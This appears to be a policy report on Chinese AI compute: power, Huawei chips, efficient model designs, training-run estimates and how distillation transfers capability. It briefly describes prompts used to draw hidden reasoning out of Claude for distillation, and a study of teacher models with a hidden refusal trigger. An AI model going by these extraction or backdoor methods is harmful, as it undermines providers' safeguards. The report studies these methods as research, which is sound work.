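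It is broadly true that China can make up for less efficient AI chips by using more chips and more power. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) made an early version of this argument in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, citing China's abundant power and a Huawei system that uses 2.6 times as much power as Nvidia's for the same computation. *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, from Tom's Hardware, puts that gap at 2.3 times and the Huawei system's total power use at four times that of Nvidia's.

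These ratings understate how much more electricity Huawei's chips use in training, where they reach a smaller share of their rated speed. Cunningham estimates that Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, does eight to ten times as much training work as a 910C. A Blackwell chip draws just under 2 kW, compared with 1.4 kW for the 910C on the same basis, so a given training run would use roughly six to seven times as much electricity on 910Cs. A country with plenty of power could supply that, but it would be expensive.

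**Enough electricity in the right places.** The evidence here is also fairly good. Suppose China received all the chips Nvidia will make in 2026, which Epoch AI estimates at 23 million H100-equivalents (H100e), but they used as much power per H100e as Huawei's chips do. At 2.1 kW per H100e, they would draw about 48 GW, or 63 GW with cooling. That is more than three times the average load of all China's computing centres today, and more than the 2026 increase in the country's peak demand. Over a year they would use about 550 billion kWh, close to the growth officials already expect in China's total annual demand. China would struggle to supply that much more power in one year, but probably could over several.

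China does not yet have enough chips to use the electricity available for AI. Huawei's estimated output for 2026 is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, which would need 1.9 GW, or 2.4 GW with cooling. The growth in electricity for computing that officials forecast would power nearly five times as many chips each year if all of it went to AI.

The same limit applies to individual projects. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* considers a 400 MW data centre that uses about 90 per cent of its power for hardware. Based on Cunningham's power figure, filling it with CloudMatrix systems would take about 250,000 chips, nearly two-fifths of the 910Cs that Huawei shipped in 2025.

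Z.ai's new 1 GW site, designed entirely for Chinese chips, would need the equivalent of about 370,000 Nvidia H100s, or more than 40 per cent of Huawei's 2026 output. According to Tom's Hardware, China can put up a 1 GW building much faster than it can make enough chips to use that power. DeepSeek reportedly plans a 1 GW site at Ulanqab, also for Huawei chips. The site could start partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. Such announcements show how much power a company can obtain, but are poor evidence of how much computing it will do.

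Weaker chips also make the shortage worse, because a company needs more of them, and therefore more scarce memory, to do the same work. Extra electricity can make up for the chips' inefficiency, but the company still has to get the additional chips.

**American power shortages.** Data centres in the United States wait years for grid connections, and developers are building gas plants on site. The IEA finds that these plants need capacity 30 to 70 per cent above the demand they serve, and that gas turbines are in short supply. OpenAI uses the comparison with China to argue for faster approval of new power plants, which would benefit it. The IEA has no such interest and describes the same delays.

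The chips Nvidia makes in 2026 would need about 25 GW of power, including cooling, while the average load of American data centres grew by about 5 GW in 2025. Not all the chips will go to the United States, but some of those that do could sit unused until power is available. Even if a third of Nvidia's output went unused, the rest would be about 17 times Huawei's output that year.

### If chip supply grows

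China would have no trouble powering the foreign chips it could get soon. The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would need about 1 GW, including cooling, so electricity doesn't explain why Beijing has kept them out of the mainland.

If domestic chip production rises sharply, power and construction could become a tighter limit than chip supply, and China's ability to build quickly would matter more than it does today. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. At Horinger's 2.1 kW per H100e, those chips would need 33 to 49 GW with cooling, three to four times the yearly growth that officials forecast for computing. Later chips should need less power per unit of computing, but how much less is unclear. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger's buildings have taken about two years from the start of shell construction to full operation. At that pace,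 companies would have to start most of the sites by 2028.

### Whether the newest chip closes the gap

Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950DT, may use about as much energy per token as Nvidia's GB300 when writing answers, a task that depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic. Cunningham estimates that a GB300 writes tokens about three times as fast as a 950DT but also draws about three times the power. Huawei's older 910C uses roughly three times as much energy per token as the 950DT.

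Epoch AI's projection for Horinger is hard to reconcile with this. The building due in 2028 adds 135 MW for about 76,000 950DT chips, or 1.8 kW each. That is almost as much as a Blackwell chip takes, so the 950DT would use nearly three times as much energy per token as the GB300. It would also need about 3.6 kW per H100-equivalent, which is more than the 910C needs. The building's power supply may be larger than its chips will need, since developers often include spare capacity. Cunningham's figure comes from a model, and the 950DT has barely begun to ship, so measurements from working systems would be a better guide than either estimate.

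If Cunningham is right, Chinese companies will not need extra electricity to serve users on the 950DT, and the argument that cheap power can make up for weaker chips applies mainly to training and to older chips. They would still need three 950DTs to match one Nvidia GB300. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 950DTs in 2026, which would generate as many tokens as roughly 107,000 GB300s. That is under 2 per cent of the number of chips Nvidia will ship that year.

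## Efficient models and what laboratories disclose about training them

A laboratory that cannot get more chips can try to use each one more efficiently. Chinese laboratories have published a great deal of research on how to do this, which is itself a source of capability and gives outsiders something to check. When a laboratory releases a model's weights, anyone can count the parameters, examine the design and time the model on their own hardware. But outsiders cannot see which chips the model was trained on, for how long, or on how much text. They can calculate whether claims about these things are possible, but can rarely confirm that they are true.

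### Four ways to save computation

A "dense" model uses every parameter to process each token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of the network into small sub-networks, called experts, and a routing step picks a few of them for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report on its V4 models, describes 384 experts in each layer of the larger model, V4-Pro. Each token uses six of them, plus one that all tokens share. As a result, V4-Pro uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters, about 3 per cent, for any one token.

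A dense model of the same size would need about 33 times as much arithmetic per token and would have to read far more from memory. At one byte per parameter, an H100 takes about 15 milliseconds to read 49 billion parameters and almost half a second to read 1.6 trillion.

The chips must hold every expert in case a token needs it, so the design does not save memory. Even at half a byte per parameter, V4-Pro takes up about 800 billion bytes, the entire memory of ten H800s. The experts are on different chips, so tokens also have to move between chips. DeepSeek wrote software that sends one group of tokens while the chips are still computing the previous group, and reports that this makes inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast. It calculates that a chip with the H800's arithmetic speed then needs a link of about 320 billion bytes a second, and that a faster link would add little. Slow links were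 the H800's main limitation under the American rules of 2022.

This saving may be close to its limit. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K2 with 32.6 billion active parameters out of 1.04 trillion, again about 3 per cent. According to Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of a post by the food-delivery company Meituan, the company's engineers think models gain little from leaving more than about 97 per cent of their parameters idle.

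DeepSeek's newer savings are in attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones to decide which of them matter. The work for a whole text grows with the square of its length, and the chip must keep stored results for every earlier token in memory. V4-Pro alternates between two shortcuts:

- Compressed sparse attention merges the stored results of every four tokens into one entry. A quick scoring step then picks the 1,024 most relevant entries for each new token.
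- Heavily compressed attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry and uses all the entries.

In a text of a million tokens, a new token draws on about 1,000 entries in one layer and 7,800 in the next, instead of a million in each. Both methods also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. DeepSeek estimates that at this length V4-Pro needs 27 per cent as much arithmetic per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10 per cent as much memory for stored results. The memory saving is probably more valuable in China, where high-bandwidth memory is scarce. On short prompts attention takes little arithmetic, and V4-Pro probably needs more arithmetic than V3.2 because it has a third more active parameters.

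Low-precision training stores and multiplies numbers with fewer bits. DeepSeek trains in 8-bit arithmetic and stores V4's experts in 4 bits, which halves the memory they need. To limit the damage from rounding to 4 bits, it applies the rounding during post-training so that the model learns to work with it. The 4-bit format does not save time on current chips, because multiplying a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one takes as long as multiplying two 8-bit numbers. The number format also affects which chips a laboratory can use. According to Cunningham, Huawei's 910C does not support DeepSeek's 8-bit format, so DeepSeek has had to convert its models to run on it, while the newer 950 series handles the format directly.

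Multi-token prediction lets a model generate text faster. During training, the model learns to predict the next two tokens instead of only the next one. When it answers a user, it treats the second prediction as a draft, checks it during the following step and keeps it if it was right. If four in five drafts were right, each reading of the parameters would produce an average of 1.8 tokens instead of one. V4 drafts one extra token, and Meituan's LongCat-2.0 drafts three. The technique slightly increases the computation needed for training.

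Few of these ideas belong to a single laboratory. Researchers at Meta published an influential version of multi-token prediction, and Meituan built its sparse attention on DeepSeek's. DeepSeek trained V4 with Muon, a method for adjusting parameters. American researchers developed Muon, and Moonshot adapted it for large models. Chinese laboratories gain a lot from this exchange because each can use what the others have already tested, though American laboratories can read the same papers.

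### Estimating the size of a training run

The two numbers that matter most for the size of a pretraining run are the model's active parameters and the amount of training text:

FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameter. The formula leaves out attention and routing, so its estimate is rough and usually low. The table applies it to models whose makers disclosed most of the inputs.

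| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated pretraining FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash (2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Meituan LongCat-2.0 (2026) | 1.6 trillion | about 48 billion | 35 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 |
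| Moonshot Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 35 trillion (assumed) | 2.2 × 10^25 |

Readers can use the result to check a laboratory's account of its hardware. DeepSeek said that pretraining V3 took 2.664 million hours on H800 chips. At their rated 8-bit speed, the chips could have done 1.9 × 10^25 operations in that time. V3 used about 17 per cent of that, so the disclosed hours were easily enough. The share is low partly because some of the calculations used 16 bits and ran at half the speed. A share above 100 per cent would have proved the claim false, and one above 60 or 70 per cent would have been suspicious.

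The table also gives some evidence that efficiency is improving. V4-Flash needed about a quarter less pretraining arithmetic than V3. In DeepSeek's tests, it still beat V3.2, a later model built on V3, on most benchmarks, but lost on some in coding and mathematics. DeepSeek attributes the improvement to better data and training methods as well as the model's design. Because the weights are public, others can repeat the tests.

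### The $5.576 million model

DeepSeek's report on V3 included one of the most quoted figures in Chinese AI. It multiplied 2.788 million H800-hours, covering pretraining and a small amount of later work, by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. The multiplication is correct, but the figure leaves out most of what it costs to develop such a model:

- Earlier research and test runs, which DeepSeek said it had excluded. Cunningham thinks a final run may use a fifth or less of a development programme's compute. At that rate, V3's computing cost would have been at least $28 million.
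- The purchase of the chips. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, which would cost about $51 million at $25,000 each, though it could use them again afterwards.
- Salaries and the collection and cleaning of data, including any text from other companies' models.
- The computing power needed to serve users.

The published cost of R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025, is even easier to misread because it covers only the post-training added to a finished V3 base model. A paper in *Nature* that September put the cost at $294,000. According to DeepSeek, 512 H800s ran for 198 hours to train an experimental version and for 80 hours to train R1 itself, and preparing examples took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total is about 147,000 chip-hours, which gives the published figure at $2 per chip-hour. Adding V3's published cost brings the total to about $5.9 million, which still excludes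 the research behind either model.

In late January 2025, many commentators argued that V3's cost showed American chip controls had failed. They said DeepSeek had nearly matched the best American models for a tiny fraction of their cost, using chips that Washington had deliberately weakened, so limits on chips could not hold back a clever laboratory. On 27 January, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company until then.

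People unfairly compared the cost of DeepSeek's final training run with American companies' entire budgets. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that month that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. That was several times the figure for V3, a newer model that Amodei considered worse. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and supports chip controls, but his figure is more comparable to V3's than the budgets were.

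The claim about weakened chips was also only partly right. Nvidia had weakened only the H800's links to other chips, and could lawfully sell it to China until October 2023. V3 is therefore good evidence that the first version of the controls was too loose. It is weak evidence about the stricter version, since DeepSeek could keep using H800s it already owned.

Efficient models are a serious problem for the export controls if Washington wants to keep Chinese laboratories from reaching a particular level of capability, because reaching any given level takes fewer chips each year. Efficiency matters less if the aim is to keep American laboratories ahead, since they can apply the same methods to more chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

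### What "trained on Chinese chips" can mean

Pretraining is the hardest stage to move to Chinese hardware, because thousands of chips must work in step for weeks and one failure can hold up the rest. Post-training is easier to move, because groups of chips can produce the model's practice attempts independently, much as they do for inference. A company that says it "trained" a model on Huawei chips could mean either stage, while one that says its model "runs" on them is claiming only that they can handle inference.

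DeepSeek's statements about V4 do not make clear which stage of the work used Huawei's chips. Cunningham recounts that DeepSeek presented its April 2026 preview as tuned for those chips, and that Huawei promised support on its 950 series but did not say which stage its hardware had been used for. Reuters then reported that some of the training had run on Huawei's Ascend chips. *DeepSeek-V4* mentions Ascend as one of two platforms on which the company tested its software for moving tokens between experts. The report's chapter on pretraining gives the number of tokens and many technical settings but names no chip. DeepSeek's disclosure for V3 was more complete, giving the type of chip, the size of the cluster and the hours.

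DeepSeek could have run some of V4's post-training on Huawei's Ascend chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training V4 models on a Huawei system, with all their parameters adjustable. This is evidence that the chips can do the work, but not that DeepSeek used them for it before the release. Cunningham estimates that the 16,000 Huawei chips DeepSeek reportedly had could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if they mostly ran V4-Flash. DeepSeek's paying customers use perhaps 3 to 10 trillion a day, so the chips could have served them and also handled much of its post-training.

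### The leaked transcript

The figure of 16,000 chips comes from a purported transcript of Liang answering investors' questions for about four hours, which circulated online in July 2026. Bloomberg reported on 25 July that DeepSeek had paused its next fundraising round and that Liang was frustrated that confidential discussions had become public. This is fairly good evidence that the meeting took place and that someone leaked an account of it, but it does not show that the text is complete or accurate. The transcript could contain mishearings, and anyone who passed it on could have edited it.

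Liang reportedly said that the 16,000 chips were worth about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips, which can be checked against Cunningham's figures. By those figures, they would be worth 5,000 to 5,500 if they were 910Cs, and 3,100 to 3,600 if they were from the 950 series. Liang's number falls between these two ranges, which makes the transcript more believable, though a well-informed forger could also have got it right.

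One Nvidia GB300 replaces about three to five Huawei chips for inference, compared with the eight to ten given in the previous section for training. At the training ratio, DeepSeek's allocation would equal 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s. Using the 4,000 figure to measure DeepSeek's capacity to train on Huawei chips therefore overstates that capacity by at least a factor of two.

Even an accurate transcript would show what Liang wanted investors to believe. In the 2024 interview he said that chips, not money, were the problem, while investors reportedly heard that DeepSeek could not afford to train the largest models. Both statements may have been true when he made them, since training costs rose a great deal in between, but each suited its audience. Precise figures that an investor could later check, such as the number of chips, deserve more trust than general statements about what the company needs.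 The figure of 16,000 chips can serve as a rough size for DeepSeek's Huawei fleet in mid-2026, though the fleet may have been larger.

### LongCat-2.0

Meituan said on 30 June 2026 that it had trained and run LongCat-2.0, from the start of pretraining, entirely on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips. It did not name the chips' maker, according to Reuters' *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*.

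The model uses 33 to 56 billion parameters for each token, depending on difficulty, and 48 billion on average. Meituan says it trained on more than 35 trillion tokens, so the run took about 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion, or 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Cunningham then estimates how long Chinese chips would need:

1. Meituan said each chip had less memory than an H800, which has 80 gigabytes. That suggests Huawei's 910B, which has 64 gigabytes and a speed of roughly 400 trillion 16-bit operations a second.
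2. At 30 per cent utilisation, the figure from Huawei's Pangu run, each chip does 120 trillion useful operations a second while training is under way.
3. Failures, restarts and delays take up some of the time. Cunningham assumes that the cluster made progress for 40 to 75 per cent of it. At the middle of that range, the average falls to about 69 trillion operations a second.
4. At that speed the run needs about 1.7 million chip-days, which is 33 or 34 days on 50,000 chips.

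Meituan's own statements fit this estimate. The Chinese news report *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026) says the cluster processed more than a trillion tokens a day once it was running steadily. At that rate, 35 trillion tokens would take up to 35 days. Tabbit reports that the run took more than a month.

The match is less impressive than it looks because the result depends heavily on the assumptions. Changing only the share of productive time moves the estimate from 26 days to 49. Meituan has also claimed much better reliability than Cunningham assumes. *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), which covers an earlier model, reports that the cluster was available for 98.48 per cent of a 30-day run. With the same reliability and 30 per cent utilisation, LongCat-2.0 would have needed 20 days. At that reliability, a 35-day run would imply utilisation of about 17 per cent. Outsiders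 cannot tell whether the chips were slow or often idle.

The same arithmetic did reveal an error in Meituan's model card, *LongCat-2.0*, which at first put the run at "millions of accelerator-hours". The run would have taken 910B chips 7 million hours at full rated speed without a pause, and 23 million at 30 per cent utilisation. A later version of the card gives the figure in accelerator-days, which is far more plausible. eesel AI's *LongCat 2.0*, a software company's blog post, identifies another error. Meituan's announcement mentions "tens of thousands" of superpods (groups of up to 48 linked machines), which would contain millions of chips. If each machine had eight chips, about 130 superpods would hold 50,000.

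The type of chip is still uncertain. Some readers inferred the newer 910C because Meituan thanked the developers of Huawei's communication software, but that software also runs on the 910B. The superpods are stronger evidence for the 910C. Their 48 machines with eight chips each make 384 chips, the same number as in Huawei's CloudMatrix system, which uses 910Cs. The 910C's 128 gigabytes of memory seem to rule it out, but each chip consists of two dies with 64 gigabytes each. If Meituan counted each die as a separate accelerator, its 50,000 accelerators would be 25,000 910Cs. The estimated training time would hardly change, because a 910C die is about as fast as a 910B.

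The evidence supports Meituan's claim as far as outside evidence can. The amount of computation fits the chips, and the design suits chips with little memory. For example, Meituan devised a special way to spread one very large block of parameters across the cluster. An invented account would probably contain fewer such details and more contradictions. But the finished weights would look the same if Meituan had trained the model partly on Nvidia chips. Meituan also had reasons to stress domestic chips, because it entered a crowded field late and Beijing wants companies to use them.

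Even if Meituan's claim is true, it does not show how much the run cost or how many failed attempts came before it. Meituan says it cut daily failures by more than 70 per cent and raised utilisation 1.5-fold, but gives no starting point for either. The claim also does not show that Chinese chips have produced a frontier model. Meituan's own tests put LongCat-2.0 slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, but independent benchmarks place it near Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model. TSMC also probably made many of the dies in Huawei's older chips, as the section on Chinese-made chips explained.

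On the assumptions behind the LongCat estimate, pretraining V4-Pro would take about 1.6 million 910B-days, or roughly 50 days on 16,000 910Cs. DeepSeek could therefore have pretrained it on Huawei chips, if it had that many in time. The best reason to doubt that it did is that it has not said so. Meituan announced its use of Chinese chips at once, and DeepSeek would have gained at least as much from doing the same. But DeepSeek may have kept quiet for other reasons, such as commercial secrecy, so its silence is only moderate evidence. Cunningham also thinks that DeepSeek and Moonshot still reserve Nvidia hardware for their most important training runs.

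### Kimi K3 and the American models

The largest Chinese training run with a public compute estimate is that of Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. Cunningham puts it at 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, though the stated inputs of 104 billion active parameters and 35 trillion tokens give 2.2 × 10^25. The difference is trivial compared with the uncertainty about the token count. Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it used, so Cunningham used LongCat's figure. If Moonshot used twice as much, the estimate would double.

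K3's reputation as a nearly frontier-class model looks remarkable because its estimated training run was about a twentieth the size of Grok 4's. The run was also less than a quarter of 10^26 FLOP, the size at which a 2023 American executive order required developers to report a run. Cunningham notes that this threshold has become a common shorthand for frontier training. He attributes K3's capability at this scale to its design, which sends each token through only 16 of its 896 experts. A threshold written for earlier models may therefore now be a weaker guide to what a model can do.

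Grok 4 may also be a poor guide to American practice, since OpenAI moved away from ever larger pretraining runs in 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites Epoch AI's finding that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than the model before it. According to the article, OpenAI had too few chips for a much larger run, and researchers had found cheaper ways to improve models. Epoch AI's researchers expected larger runs to resume with GPT-6.

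The comparison is also uneven because the K3 estimate covers only pretraining. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* says that pretraining made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Laboratories now use much more compute for post-training, generating synthetic data and running models that score other models' answers. A laboratory with many chips can do far more work on a model than its pretraining run suggests. If Chinese and American pretraining runs are now closer in size than people assumed, much of the American advantage must lie in that later work and in the number of experiments run beforehand.

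Chinese chips could handle a training run the size of K3's. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs would need about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146, while the same number of GB300s would need about five. To finish in 90 days, a laboratory would need about 27,000 950DTs. But if the final run uses a fifth of the whole programme's compute, the programme would need about 33,000 of these chips for a year. Cunningham allows for more, 50,000 to 100,000 chips for much of a year. DeepSeek's reported 16,000 would fall well short of either figure.

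## What distillation is and what it can transfer

Published research is open to everyone, but a laboratory can also learn directly from a competitor's model. People often call this "reverse engineering", but the phrase covers at least six activities. Reading a competitor's papers gives engineers its methods, which they must still apply with their own chips and data. Building on open weights gives them the trained parameters, with the owner's permission. Testing a rival's product shows them what is possible and where the product fails, but adds nothing to their own model. Stealing weights means breaking into a company's computers and copying the files, so the thief gets the whole model without having to train it.

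Distillation covers only the remaining two, which are training a model on a rival's outputs and training it on extracted reasoning that the rival hides from its customers. Engineers call the model that supplies the outputs the teacher and the model that trains on them the student. The student keeps its own design and pretraining, and the teacher's examples adjust what it has already learned.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

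Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted to shrink large networks into cheaper ones. A network that sorts images gives every possible label a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose it scores a photograph 10 for a BMW, 5 for a rubbish lorry and 0 for a carrot. The probabilities are then 99.3, 0.7 and 0.005 per cent. The wrong answers are informative, because they show that a BMW looks more like a lorry than a carrot, but numbers this small have almost no effect on training. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided each score by a "temperature", T, before converting it:

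Probability of label i = exp(score of i ÷ T) ÷ sum over all labels j of exp(score of j ÷ T)

At T = 5, the same scores give 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The student trains at the same temperature to minimise this loss:

Loss = (1 − w) × T² × C(teacher's probabilities, student's probabilities at T) + w × C(correct label, student's probabilities at T = 1)

C is the cross-entropy, −Σ p log q, where p is the target probability of each label and q is the probability the student gives it. It is lowest when the two match. Raising the temperature T weakens the first term's influence on training by a factor of about T², and multiplying the term by T² restores it. Hinton and colleagues got their best results with a small w, so the student learned mostly from the teacher.

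They tested the method on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the usual way made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. In another test, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected one setting that made it answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s only from the probabilities the large network gave for images of other digits.

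### Training on text, reasoning and grades

A language model's labels are tokens, and it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each step. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal enough of these probabilities for a customer to match them, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open American model Olmo 3, wrote that article in February 2026. Customers receive text, so the student trains on that:

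Loss = −Σ log(student's probability of the token the teacher wrote)

Distilling from another model's text uses the same next-token training that laboratories use in pretraining. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces the approach to a 2016 paper by Kim and Rush.

Text carries less information than probabilities because it shows only the token the teacher picked at each step. With enough text, the student can still learn the teacher's common habits, but rare ones may hardly appear in it. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) describes teachers with a hidden trigger that made them refuse a request nearly every time. Students trained on the teachers' text picked up little of this behaviour, while students that matched probabilities could pick up much more. But broad traits passed easily through text, and students even gained benchmark-related behaviour from number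 sequences the teacher wrote.

The table lists the main forms of distillation and the access each one needs.

| Form | What the student trains on | Access to the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Probability matching | The teacher's probabilities for each possible token | The weights, or an interface that returns the probabilities |
| Sampled text | Finished answers | Ordinary customer access |
| Reasoning traces | The working before each answer | An open-weight model, or a way to draw out what a closed one hides |
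| Tool-use records | Commands, their results and the next steps | Ordinary customer access |
| Grading | The student's own attempts, scored by the teacher | Ordinary customer access |

"Ordinary access" here means whatever a customer can technically do, which may be more than the seller permits. American companies' terms forbid using their models' outputs to build competing models. Anthropic does not sell access to its model Claude in China, so a Chinese laboratory would need an intermediary for any kind of distillation from Claude.

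Companies hide reasoning traces partly because the traces are good training material. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. It solved 3.4 per cent of the test problems when it trained only on questions and answers, and 52 to 55 per cent when it trained on full traces from frontier models. When it trained on the summaries that companies show instead of traces, its score fell in between. The score from questions and answers alone is probably so low because a model trained on bare answers learns to answer without working through the problem.

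If a provider hides a model's reasoning, a customer can try to recover it by asking the model to reconstruct it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one set of prompts that asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. The result may differ from the model's original reasoning.

Customers can collect tool-use records without any such trick. When a model repairs a program, it runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next. The commands usually run on the customer's machines, so the customer sees everything except any hidden reasoning between the steps.

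A teacher model that grades a student model's answers passes on its judgement but none of its text. Paying to use a rival's model as the grader throughout a training run would be expensive. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on R1, describes how the experimental version, R1-Zero, was trained by scoring its attempts at problems. The run took 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. Simple rules could check most of them, whereas a paid teacher would have had to read every one. It is cheaper to collect enough of the teacher's judgements to train one's own grader. DeepSeek trained one of R1's graders on 66,000 pairs of answers compared by its own V3 model.

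### What the experiments found

By 2023 several groups had trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. About 70 crowd workers compared these imitators' answers with ChatGPT's in a blind test on 255 prompts, and rated some 70 per cent of the best imitators' answers as equal or better. The imitators had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, but on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving they did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse.

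Imitating one narrow skill worked much better. After training on about 6,000 questions and answers modelled on a single factual quiz, a student model came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that quiz. Gudibande and colleagues argued that ChatGPT had learned its broader knowledge from a huge amount of text, and that an imitation set about a thousandth the size of a pretraining corpus could not replace that text.

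Researchers showed that reasoning could transfer with very few examples if the student was already strong. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,000 questions with reasoning traces written by Google's Gemini, then selected 1,000 difficult and varied ones. They trained a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model, on these. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) describes a similar test with 920 examples from DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek itself used 800,000. The table compares the results on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, with those of models that learned only by reinforcement learning, the attempt-and-score method behind R1-Zero.

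| Training of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model | Teacher (its score) | Examples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | – | 26.7% |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (60.0%) | 1,000 | 50.0% |
| *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* | DeepSeek-R1 (79.8%) | 920 | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek's distilled model | DeepSeek-R1 (79.8%) | 800,000 | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek's reinforcement learning only | None | – | 47.0% |
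| Best of three other models with reinforcement learning only | None | 17,000 | 50.6% |

These scores are less precise than they look because the competition has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, and both small example sets drew on questions from earlier years of the same competition. But the gains from distillation are too large for either factor to explain.

A thousand examples cannot contain much mathematics, and a model that Muennighoff and colleagues used as a grader marked only 53.6 per cent of their traces correct. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes that the ability to reason was already latent in the pretrained weights. On that view, the traces taught the student to work at length and check itself, using knowledge it already had. The student's results on GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science, support this view, because GPQA depends more on knowledge and the student's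 score rose only from 49.0 to 56.6 per cent. The choice of examples also mattered, since sets of 1,000 that Muennighoff and colleagues chose at random or by a single criterion gave scores about 30 per cent lower on average.

The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 7 chip-hours, while DeepSeek's run for R1-Zero took about 101,000 H800-hours. R1-Zero was far stronger, scoring 77.9 per cent on the same competition, and the 7 hours exclude the computing used to build Qwen and Gemini. Even so, the comparison shows that distillation saves most of the computing needed to discover by trial and error how to reason.

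How much a model gains from distillation depends heavily on the student. DeepSeek trained its smaller models on the same 800,000 examples from R1, but the Qwen versions scored 28.9 per cent with 1.5 billion parameters, 55.5 per cent with 7 billion and 72.6 per cent with 32 billion. A version of Meta's Llama with 70 billion parameters scored 70.0 per cent, slightly below the Qwen model less than half its size. A laboratory that cannot pretrain a good model would therefore gain much less from the same teacher.

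Distillation does not always beat reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) compares the two on models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, using the same questions for both, and finds that reinforcement learning gave the larger improvement for every model but one. Its distilled models saw one trace per question and went through the data once, which is far less training than DeepSeek's received. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) collects results from companies that tried both methods on small models. DeepSeek's distilled model averaged 71.55 on four tests, against 58.45 for reinforcement learning alone, but the French company Mistral's scores were much closer, at 60.71 and 58.91. Distillation is reliably cheap, but how it compares with reinforcement learning depends on the student model, the data and the effort put into the reinforcement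 learning.

### How a student can surpass its teacher

In all of these experiments where the teacher was measured, the student performed worse than the teacher. A student can still surpass its teacher, because a laboratory can also improve it by methods other than distillation.

A student can surpass its teacher by training only on the teacher's best work. DeepSeek-R1 solved 79.8 per cent of the AIME problems when it had one attempt at each, but with 64 attempts it found a correct solution to 90.0 per cent of them. If a laboratory can check the answers, it can train the student only on the correct ones, including solutions to problems that the teacher usually gets wrong. It can also use several teachers, taking examples in each subject from the best one. Copying a single teacher without this selection sometimes works too. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* cites work from 2018 in which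 a student with the same design as its teacher generalised better than the teacher did.

The student can also keep learning without a teacher. R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent in training that used no example traces. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at the American AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled data mainly gives a model a starting point, and that the large gains come when it practises on problems with checkable answers. The student has to practise with its own attempts, because another model's attempts do not show what the student gets wrong. Zyphra also trains on other models' outputs, so its researcher has some reason to play down their importance, but the R1-Zero result supports the argument.

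Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Opus. Lambert's guess, as an outsider, is that good distillation from internal versions of Opus explains this.

### How much text is involved

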